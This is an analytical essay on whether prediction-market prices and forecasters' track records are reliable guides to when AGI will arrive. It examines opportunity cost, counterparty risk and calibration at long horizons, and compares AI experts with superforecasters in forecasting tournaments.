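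The pricing result depends somewhat on the measure of price. Maresca used the last trade, as Kalshi does. With the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, which Polymarket uses, the longer wait added only 0.40 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

This is somewhat reassuring for AGI prices, and it agrees with the earlier example in which a four-year wait drove away most traders but moved the price by only 1.5 cents. However, there are several reasons not to take 0.72 points as an estimate for AGI.

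In the simulation, time passed only after trading had finished. A trader could buy a contract in round two and sell it in round six without losing any interest, while on a real exchange those rounds might be months apart. This may be why the longer wait reduced trading volume by only 11%. The design also let traders correct prices for free before the wait began.

The simulated traders also had excellent information. With 200 draws each, they would mostly have agreed to within a few points, whereas people disagree about AGI by decades. The program asked every trader for a decision in every round, so no market was neglected. Maresca had also dropped traders with low risk tolerance after pilot runs because they rarely took part.

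The interest rate was 4%, which matched the safe return and was higher than Kalshi's current rate, now well below bond yields. Two years is also only half the remaining life of Kalshi's last AGI contract.

It is unclear whether language models behave enough like human traders. Maresca cites research in which markets of language models priced assets more rationally than human markets did, with smaller bubbles. He argues that this makes them a clean test of opportunity cost, which affects rational traders too. His argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect but less convincing for its size, since human traders may give up a four-year position out of boredom long before the opportunity cost would justify it.

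### What is a dollar worth after AGI?

The discussion so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whichever way the contract resolves. That is reasonable for a contract on the Super Bowl, but a Yes contract on AGI pays only if AGI has arrived or a company says it has. If AGI makes most goods very cheap, an extra dollar may matter little. If it kills everyone, the dollar is worth nothing, so even someone certain of this outcome has no reason to buy Yes. The Christ contract had the same problem, because a believer would expect to have little use for the winnings.

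The price can change a lot if a dollar is worth more or less after AGI. Let *v* be the value of a dollar in a world with AGI relative to one without it. If we ignore the wait, a trader with belief *q* is indifferent between buying and selling at a price of *qv*/(*qv* + 1 − *q*). If *q* is 30% and *v* is 1, that price is 30 cents. It falls to about 18 cents if a dollar is worth half as much after AGI. It rises to about 46 cents if a dollar is worth twice as much, for example because the trader expects to lose a job to AI and need savings.

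The same trader with the same forecast could therefore set the price at 18, 30 or 46 cents. A reader who sees 18 cents can't tell whether the trader doubts AGI will arrive or expects it but doesn't care about being rich afterward. Short-range accuracy doesn't help, because how much people value a dollar doesn't depend on next month's benchmark score.

The problem is smaller for the contracts that exist. Kalshi's ladders pay on an announcement, and a company could easily announce AGI years before the technology transformed the economy, which would give the winner time to spend the payout. Money kept its value after OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026. A contract that paid only once machines could do every job better than people would have the full problem.

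### Shares as a rival bet on AGI

Someone who expects AGI can also buy shares in companies that would profit from it, and AGI's effect on shareholders can distort the price of a Yes contract. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* argues that few people want extra money more in good times than in bad, so assets that pay off in good times sell for less than their expected value. Prices for bets on coin flips and sports stay fair because enough traders are otherwise indifferent to the outcome. AGI is different if it would move the whole stock market. If shares soar when AGI arrives, a Yes contract pays out when shareholders are already rich, so its price should be below the real probability. If AGI would ruin most shareholders, the contract works as insurance, and its price should be above the real probability.

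Shares also change the opportunity cost, especially for the people who are most confident about AGI. Suppose a portfolio of AI shares would triple over four years if AGI arrives and gain 20% if it doesn't. An optimist who gives AGI an 80% chance expects the portfolio to grow 2.64-fold, while a skeptic who gives it 10% expects 1.38-fold growth. Counting Kalshi's interest as in the table, the optimist would buy Yes only below about 35 cents, and the skeptic would buy No as long as Yes costs more than about 25 cents. Any trade between them would therefore happen at about 25 to 35 cents, even though the average of their probabilities is 45%.

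These returns are invented. Kalshi's price of 62 cents in March for an announcement before 2031 suggests that its Yes buyers weren't reasoning this way. Some may have had no interest in shares, and others might have expected an announcement that wouldn't move share prices. But the optimists with the most money can buy shares instead of trading in a small prediction market, and if they do, AGI contract prices will lean toward the views of the traders who remain.

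### Will the exchange still be there to pay?

A four-year contract is also a bet that the exchange will survive for four years. Rothschild and Pennock (2014) studied Intrade and the British betting exchange Betfair in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*. They list counterparty risk, the danger that the other party fails to pay, among the costs that reduce the value of any contract. Intrade stopped trading in 2013. On Kalshi, the two sides together put up the whole dollar in advance, so the exchange failing or a regulator freezing its accounts is a greater danger than the loser being unable to pay.

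The risk of losing everything held on the exchange works like a higher interest rate, because it reduces the value of Yes and No alike. Suppose a trader puts that risk at 2% a year. For a 30% belief and a four-year contract that pays interest, the band of prices at which the trader would buy neither side widens from 28.3–33.9 cents to about 26–39 cents. A small yearly risk can undo most of what the interest achieved. A trader who puts the risk at 0.2% a year can ignore it.

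AGI might also endanger the exchange, for instance by disrupting financial markets or the courts. Only Yes buyers would suffer from that, since No pays if AGI hasn't arrived. If there were a 20% chance that the exchange couldn't pay after AGI and no such risk otherwise, someone with a 30% belief would value Yes at 24 cents and No at 70, even before allowing for the wait. The price of Yes could then fall to 24 cents before this trader had a reason to buy it. An announcement contract is again safer, because the exchange would only need to keep operating for the few days it takes to settle.

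## What happens to accuracy as the horizon lengthens?

If tying up money for years keeps traders from correcting prices, then prices from long before an event should match outcomes less closely than prices from shortly before it, and they should mostly err toward 50%. Market data broadly fit this pattern, but results from forecasting platforms and expert forecasts are more mixed. Very little of the evidence covers horizons as long as those of the longer AGI questions.

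### Distant prices sit too close to 50%

Page and Clemen compared prices with outcomes in 1,787 Intrade markets that each ran for more than a month. The data included over 500,000 transactions, enough to estimate the error separately at different price levels. Prices were reasonably well calibrated when the outcome was near. When it was further off, traders underpriced likely events and overpriced unlikely ones. The profit from exploiting these errors would have been attractive only to traders whose other investments offered fairly poor returns, as we would expect from the no-trade band.

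Le's comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket prices measures the same error with a calibration slope. To apply the slope, one converts a price to odds, raises the odds to the power of the slope and converts the result back to a probability. A 30-cent price means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. With a slope of 1, the event happens 30% of the time. With a slope of 1.32, the odds fall to 0.33, a probability of about 25%, while a 70-cent price becomes 75%. A slope above 1 therefore means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. These examples ignore the intercept Le also fitted, which shifts all the probabilities up or down.

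Le divided Kalshi trades into 216 groups by topic, size and time left before the market closed, and fitted a slope to each group. The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. For each topic, the table shows the slopes with trades of all sizes combined, and the probability that a 30-cent price would imply when the market is more than a month from closing.

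| Topic | Last hour | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month | Meaning of 30¢ over 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 19% |
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 19% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 24% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 24% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 27% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 31% |

About half of the variation among the 216 slopes is estimation noise, so small differences in the table mean little. After allowing for the noise, Le still found that horizon explained about 19% of the variation, more than topic or trade size. Polymarket prices also moved closer to 50% at long horizons on the three topics that Le could compare.

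Political prices were no more accurate in larger trades. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a calibration slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The difference was smaller and less certain on Polymarket.

### What the slopes imply for AGI contracts

AI is not one of Le's topics, and the other topics are a poor guide to AI's slope because Le's model predicted slopes badly for any topic left out of the fitting. Slopes differ widely even within politics. Depending on the horizon, they ran from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. A contract on what OpenAI will announce could resemble either group or neither.

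The longest horizon in the table also starts at only one month. The Kalshi trades in Le's data run from July 2021 to the end of 2025 and include only contracts that had resolved, so no trade can have come more than four and a half years before its outcome. Most were probably much closer.

Counting only resolved contracts creates another problem when measuring accuracy on AGI contracts. If a contract has a 2031 deadline and pays as soon as a company announces AGI, it can resolve early only as Yes. In a sample of such contracts that had resolved by the end of 2028, every one would have resolved Yes, whatever the true chance had been.

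Prices with a high slope can still be very informative. Politics had by far the worst calibration of Le's six topics but also the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports. Political prices were too close to 50%, but they separated likely events from unlikely ones very well. Someone who knew the slope could correct the prices and get an excellent forecast.

For AGI, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. In March, Kalshi's price for any company announcing AGI before 2031 was 62 cents. Correcting it with a slope of 1.32 would give a probability of about 66%, and the political slope of 1.73 would give 70%. But Bartlett and O'Hara found optimism among Yes buyers in single-name markets, which is a reason to go below 62%. Both corrections lower the estimate only for cheap contracts. For example, Kalshi's April price for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was 15 cents.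 A slope of 1.32 would give about 9%, and optimism among Yes buyers would be another reason to think the price was too high.

### Is the cost of waiting to blame?

Page and Clemen modeled opportunity cost as the cause of poor accuracy at long horizons, and Maresca also blames it. It probably explains only part of what Le found.

If a sports contract trades at 20 cents several months before it resolves, Le's slope of 1.74 implies a true chance of about 8%. A trader who knows this and can earn 5% a year elsewhere should be willing to bet against the event at any price above about 10 cents if the wait is six months, or above 12 cents if it is a year. The wait would have to be almost three years before the trader would not bet against the event at 20 cents. A six-month wait could explain that price only if the trader could earn about 32% a year elsewhere.

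Entertainment contracts also tie up money, yet their prices more than a month ahead were not biased toward 50%. They may have had shorter waits than other contracts in that category, which has no upper limit. Kalshi has also paid interest on positions since October 2024, a period that includes the last 15 months of Le's data. Comparing slopes before and after that date would be a useful test, although Kalshi's traders and markets changed a good deal over the same period.

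Page and Clemen list other possible causes, including the budget effect that Manski described and people's tendency to give too much weight to small probabilities. People also tend to start by giving every listed outcome the same chance, which is 50% on a Yes/No question, and then adjust too little. This could matter more at long range, where traders have less evidence to move them away from their starting point. If causes like these are important, paying interest would leave much of the error in place.

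Metaculus provides a rough check because its users tie up no money. Its combined forecasts on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions were also too close to 50%, but by about the same amount less than a year ahead as further out. Forecasts can evidently have this bias even when no money is tied up, but the cost of tying up money may still partly explain why the bias in market prices grows with the horizon.

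Prices don't always become better calibrated as an event approaches. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied about 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices were close to perfectly calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope rose to 1.62 for basketball and 4.56 for ice hockey, where teams priced at 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people with losing bets were paying too much to limit their losses, but the data can't rule out other explanations.

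Overall accuracy can also improve while some prices get worse. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, followed contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Brier scores generally improved between 48 hours and one hour before the day's peak, but six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 points too expensive. Both studies cover hours rather than years, but they show why it would be unwise to extend the rise from 0.99 to 1.32 in a straight line to 2031.

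### Why long-range forecasts can get better scores

On PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record probabilities for almost anything, forecasts about the distant future scored better than those about the near future. The average Brier score was 0.162 both for forecasts less than a year ahead and for those one to three years ahead. It was 0.149 at three to five years and 0.140 beyond five years. These figures come from about 47,500 forecasts, of which 1,369 were for more than five years ahead.

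The most likely explanation is that the long-range questions were easier. People answered them more confidently, and that confidence was mostly justified. If every forecast had been perfectly calibrated, the expected Brier score would have been 0.138 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.118 for those beyond five years. The actual scores were worse by similar amounts, 0.024 and 0.022. The mix of experienced and inexperienced users was similar at each horizon, so it doesn't seem to account for the improvement.

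Differences in question difficulty can reverse a trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a site has two kinds of question, and lower scores are better. On close votes in parliament, forecasts score 0.15 a month ahead and 0.22 six months ahead. On slow trends such as population growth, they score 0.05 six months ahead and 0.12 six years ahead. Accuracy falls with distance on both kinds. But if 90% of the six-month forecasts are about votes, their average score is about 0.20, while the six-year forecasts are all about slow trends and average 0.12. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that forecasts are more accurate six years ahead than six months ahead.

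Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, forecasts made further from the outcome then score very slightly worse, though on PredictionBook this is clear only for questions with at least ten forecasts. On Metaculus, there was no clear relationship between how long a question stayed open and its scores. On PredictionBook, questions that stayed open longer tended to get better scores, as one would expect if users chose easier subjects for their long-range questions.

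These data can't show how far ahead forecasting becomes useless. On PredictionBook, one type of curve fitted to the Brier scores reaches 0.24, barely better than chance, after about 18 years, and another reaches it in less than a day. On Metaculus, the first type reaches it after about 3.6 years and the second after 75 days. On both platforms, the curve that takes longer to reach 0.24 fits the data only marginally better. Any estimate made by extending such a curve to AGI therefore depends mostly on which type is chosen.

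AGI questions are probably not easy to forecast. Population forecasts can rely on long, stable trends, and a forecaster who knows little about a government can still be confident that it will not fall this year. But experts who have thought hard about AGI disagree by decades about when it will arrive. An average score of 0.140 on PredictionBook's long-range questions is therefore little reason to expect a similar score on AGI.

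### Distant events happen less often than people expect

Events also happened less often than PredictionBook and Metaculus users predicted, and the gap was larger for forecasts further ahead. A straight-line correction, fitted to half of the forecasts from PredictionBook's more active users, lowers a 60% forecast to 55% for events less than a year away and to 41% for events more than five years away. The correction is rough, and beyond the first year it did not work especially well on the other half of the forecasts.

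One possible reason is that most of the questions ask whether something new will happen. When the deadline is far off, people may be reluctant to give a plausible story a low probability, even if similar stories have rarely come true. Questions about whether AGI will arrive by a certain date have the same form.

For forecasts three to five years ahead, the PredictionBook correction would lower Kalshi's 62% to about 47%, while Le's slopes would raise it to between 66% and 70%. Neither dataset includes AGI contracts, and a correction for hobbyists may not suit people who bet money. Still, a reader could reasonably adjust the price for its horizon in either direction, and the results differ by about 20 points.

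AI might also be an exception to the rule that things happen less often than people expect, since forecasters in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analyzed underestimated progress on benchmarks. That tournament is the most direct evidence on how accuracy on AI questions changes with the horizon. Accuracy showed no clear decline up to about two years ahead, but with only 69 questions, a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

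Metaculus started only in 2015, so it has had little time to build a longer record. Its combined forecasts on all subjects scored 0.151 less than a year ahead and about 0.17 further out. In an early set of its data, the longest gap between a forecast and the outcome was 1,387 days, or less than four years. There appears to be no recent published count of questions that can be scored five or more years ahead, but there should be more of them by now, since a question from 2018 that resolved in 2025 would qualify.

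### Expert forecasts over one to five years

Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania has collected the best evidence on how accurately experts forecast at longer range. In the 1980s and 1990s, he asked specialists for thousands of probability estimates about politics and economics. He later wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance five years out, which people often take to mean that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

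Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports only a small decline in accuracy at longer horizons. Experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one to two years ahead, and by about 16 points for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. Their forecasts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer one. People forecasting outside their own field did about equally well. This supports carry-over only in a weak sense, because the experts' short-range forecasts were not very accurate to begin with.

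In the Good Judgment Project, the later tournament that identified superforecasters, ordinary forecasters were on the correct side of 50% about as often as chance would predict roughly 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. This gives some support for trusting superforecasters a year ahead, but most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

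### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A few of Tetlock's early questions looked much further ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters judged how likely each of about 20 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test. In 1997, they also judged whether borders would change or regions would secede in 40 cases. The 13 forecasters in 1988 included four experts on nuclear proliferation. The 34 in 1997 included 11 proliferation experts and nine experts on borders and secession.

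The table compares their Brier scores with a baseline that assigns every case a probability equal to that period's overall rate of change. Nobody could have known this rate in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
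| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts about both borders and nuclear weapons became less accurate at longer range, but error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders, where experts had no advantage at five years. On nuclear weapons, experts were slightly ahead at five years and clearly ahead at 25. When a country did become a nuclear power within 25 years, experts had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% for non-experts. Experts also raised fewer false alarms.

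Some growth in error is unavoidable, because more countries change in 25 years than in five and it is easier to score well on rare events. The baseline's error grew by 0.08 on both subjects, while the forecasters' error grew by about 0.04 on nuclear weapons and 0.09 on borders. So the difference between the subjects seems to reflect what the forecasters knew.

This is some of the best available evidence for carry-over. Proliferation experts knew which governments felt threatened and had weapons programs, and that knowledge stayed useful for decades. If people who make accurate one-year forecasts about AI have similarly lasting knowledge, such as a sound understanding of what drives progress, their advantage might also hold over longer horizons.

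The evidence is thin, however. It compares only two subjects, and the nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects with known causes, which gave forecasters a good chance of success, and they acknowledge that the period was placid.

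The shortest horizon in the study was five years, slightly longer than the time left on Kalshi's longest-dated AGI contract. The study therefore can't show whether forecasters who are accurate over one year are also accurate over five. Its 10- and 25-year results are more relevant to unpaid forecasts on sites such as Metaculus. Averages of several people's forecasts beat the baseline on both subjects and at every horizon, which is somewhat encouraging for those sites. Averaging helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more sophisticated method.

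Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthened. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower chances for the longer periods than this formula implies. The formula assumes the risk stays constant, which need not be true of AGI, but someone extending a one-year AGI forecast to ten years could easily make the same mistake. A constant 9% chance each year, roughly what Kalshi's OpenAI ladder implied for 2028 and 2029, gives a 61% chance over ten years.

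### When the event has never happened before

AGI may be more like nuclear war, which the 1997 forecasters also judged, than like border changes. Neither AGI nor nuclear war has a track record for estimating how often it happens, and forecasts of each can be checked against only one outcome.

On average, proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while non-experts put it at 13% and 18%. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred before 2007, the experts' reasoning would have been the same, but they would have scored worse than the non-experts.

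The experts' better scores at 10 or 25 years also don't help in choosing a longer-range forecast, because the two groups nearly agreed about the more distant future. Experts gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within 50 years and 40% within 100 years, while non-experts gave 30% and 42%. If the same is true of AI, knowing who predicted next year's benchmarks best might not change anyone's estimate for 2050.

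### What can older predictions teach?

Scoring past predictions would be quicker than running prospective studies, which take decades. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that people can learn very little from old long-range forecasts.

Many long-range predictions are too vague to score. One, made in 1964, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether that would include a program that beats people at chess, or one that passes IQ tests but can do nothing else. Other predictions are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to score them. Most come without probabilities, so we can't tell whether a wrong prediction was a confident claim or a guess. Researchers also rarely asked ordinary people the same questions or recorded what a simple trend would have predicted, so a high success rate may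 only mean that the questions were easy.

Few of the old forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check their predictions. Even when one method did better than another, the studies could seldom show why. It is also hard to know how far success on one kind of question applies to another, and the same problem arises when people extend benchmark forecasts to AGI.

Scoring old predictions can introduce errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of several hundred long-range forecasts, including one from 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The forecast was fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the study marked it wrong. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and employment had already reached 55% in 1985.

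Forecasting practice has improved on several of these points. Exchanges and platforms now record a probability every time someone trades or forecasts, and publish rules for resolving each question. Forecasters have points or money at stake. For events that are hard to define, Muehlhauser suggested naming judges in advance, and the Metaculus AGI question allows for a panel. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected short- and long-range probabilities from the same people. Tetlock's 25-year questions were still open when Muehlhauser wrote, but have since been scored, partly at his urging.

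Even with better records, a researcher who collects a thousand ten-year forecasts in 2026 will have to wait until 2036 to score them all. A single war or pandemic could also make hundreds of them wrong at once.

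## Are people who forecast AI well over one year better guides to AGI?

To learn whether people with good short-range records share a view of AGI, researchers only need the same people to answer short-range and AGI questions and the short-range ones to resolve. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, now allows this comparison.

### The tournament and its first results

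The XPT brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They worked for four months in several stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 XPT questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Some of the forecasts were more than two and a half years old by then, so "short-range" in the XPT can mean well over a year.

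According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, even on questions in the experts' own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

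Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule is much use for AGI. The first implies that AGI will never arrive, and the second needs a trend to extend, but there is no agreed measure of progress toward AGI.

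The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy is, so far, limited evidence of whose views on those risks are most credible.

These correlations are about risk and don't show whether accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner or later than other people do. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 and still think it will be safe.

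Accuracy in predicting other participants' forecasts did correlate with views on risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the participants who did this best were much less worried. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

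The paper suggests that people who predicted others well may have understood their opponents' arguments better. But people with unusual views may simply assume that others share them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts of it would be. This mistake lowers their score whether or not they are right about the risk.

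### Did the AI questions favor shorter timelines?

The groups had similar overall scores but differed clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many fields) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
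| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, but superforecasters were further off on every question. Superforecasters also thought early AGI was less likely. In the XPT, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median AI expert gave 9% and the median superforecaster 1%. The group with the better record on AI therefore seems to have had the shorter timelines too.

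How much this should change a reader's estimate depends on whether the four results were independent. Suppose we treat each group as one forecaster and trust both equally at first. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results are between 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, we would multiply the ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they should count as one result, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

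If we weight the experts over the superforecasters by 3 to 1, the combined forecast for AGI by 2030 is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1, or 7%. At 65 to 1 it is almost 9%, compared with 5% if we weight the groups equally. Favoring the more accurate group therefore raises the estimate by no more than 4 points. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the four AI questions, but they still underestimated progress, so their 9% may be too low as well.

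The 9% figure also comes from only five AI experts, as Hadshar notes. The median among the 12 to 15 experts from all fields who answered was 3%. More people answered a post-tournament survey question on the chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or an economic transformation of similar size. The median was 20% among 23 AI experts and 13% among 78 superforecasters, a much smaller gap in relative terms.

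These answers are hard to reconcile. In the tournament, superforecasters put a 20.5% chance on Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists, higher than the 13% they later gave for AGI by 2070. The different definitions may explain this. But in the later survey, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. If people's stated views on AGI depend this much on how the question is asked, it will be hard to find a relationship between those views and anything else.

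Comparing AI experts with superforecasters is a weak test because the two groups differ in what they have studied, what they read and whom they talk to, and any of these could affect both their benchmark forecasts and their views on AGI. A better test would be whether, among superforecasters alone, those who did best on the AI questions expected AGI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its results includes no such comparison of individual forecasters for AI.

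An older set of forecasts favors neither faster nor slower views of AI progress. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do narrow tasks, such as explaining its moves in a game or writing a good high school essay. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* checked their median forecasts in early 2023 and found a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every advance to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29).

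These scores depend on judgment calls. Readers disputed whether AI could yet translate as well as a bilingual person or beat the best players of the video game StarCraft. The AI system in Microsoft's Bing search engine narrowly missed the cutoff, and counting it would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.24. One reader pointed out that when AI experts answered similar questions in 2022, they said several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do those tasks within months.

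From 2016 to early 2023, the typical expert forecast AI progress better than someone who expected everything sooner, but from late 2022 to 2025, people who expected faster progress did better. A forecaster who always leaned the same way would therefore have looked skilled in one period and mediocre in the other.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 tests the link between short-range accuracy and timelines more directly, because it scored individuals and asked when they expected HLMI. Most of its 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. The table below shows the results that Epoch AI analyzed. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how often it did.

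| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
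| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The ranges were about the right width or slightly too wide on most benchmarks, but clearly too narrow on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure for revenue was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only some of the error. Someone who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

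The median forecaster also put the chances that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to tell us much.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later scored an average of +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

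The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.17 on the difference, so the later group's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to +0.24. A large difference between the groups is therefore unlikely, given that the scale runs from −6 to 2. This makes the survey better evidence of no relationship than a tiny sample would be.

The groups made different forecasts but scored about the same. The early-HLMI group's higher forecasts helped it on Cybench and OSWorld, where progress beat the median forecast, but hurt it on SWE-bench Verified. If the results on all five benchmarks had missed the median forecast in the same direction, one group would probably have scored better.

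A few people with short timelines did very well. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But all three had agreed to publish their names with their forecasts, and they study AI progress for a living. Their success didn't come just from expecting everything to happen fast, since one of their best questions was public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than most people expected. Their worst questions were benchmarks on which they predicted too much progress.

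The project also notes that the median participant expected HLMI by 2030 and that benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. This inference is weak because the group that expected HLMI later did at least as well on the same benchmarks, so one could just as easily infer a later date. The difference between Lifland's and Erdil's timelines shows that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about HLMI.

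The survey also covered only part of the disagreement about AGI. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the "later" group mostly expected it in the 2030s. We can't tell from this whether people who expect HLMI in 2070 forecast benchmarks better or worse.

Some of the scores reflect when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the top score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for that benchmark was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterward. A mediocre forecaster who answered after the announcement could easily beat a good one who answered before it.

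A second survey, which closed on 25 January, again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, this time for 2026. AI Digest cannot score it in full until the year ends. Repeating the comparison would show whether the two groups still perform alike in a year when AI has advanced much faster than many people expected.

### What expert panels have got wrong since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Because the panel asks about both near and distant events, it could eventually provide a much better person-level test than the XPT.

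One of its early results shows the same tendency to underestimate AI. In the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best accuracy on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The same panel's median AGI date of 2050 may well be too late, but the evidence so far is one-sided. If an expert predicts that AI will reach some level in 2030, AI could reach it in 2026 and show that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show in 2026 that the forecast was too early. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as those in the AI Digest survey, avoid this problem, and they included an overestimate as well as underestimates.

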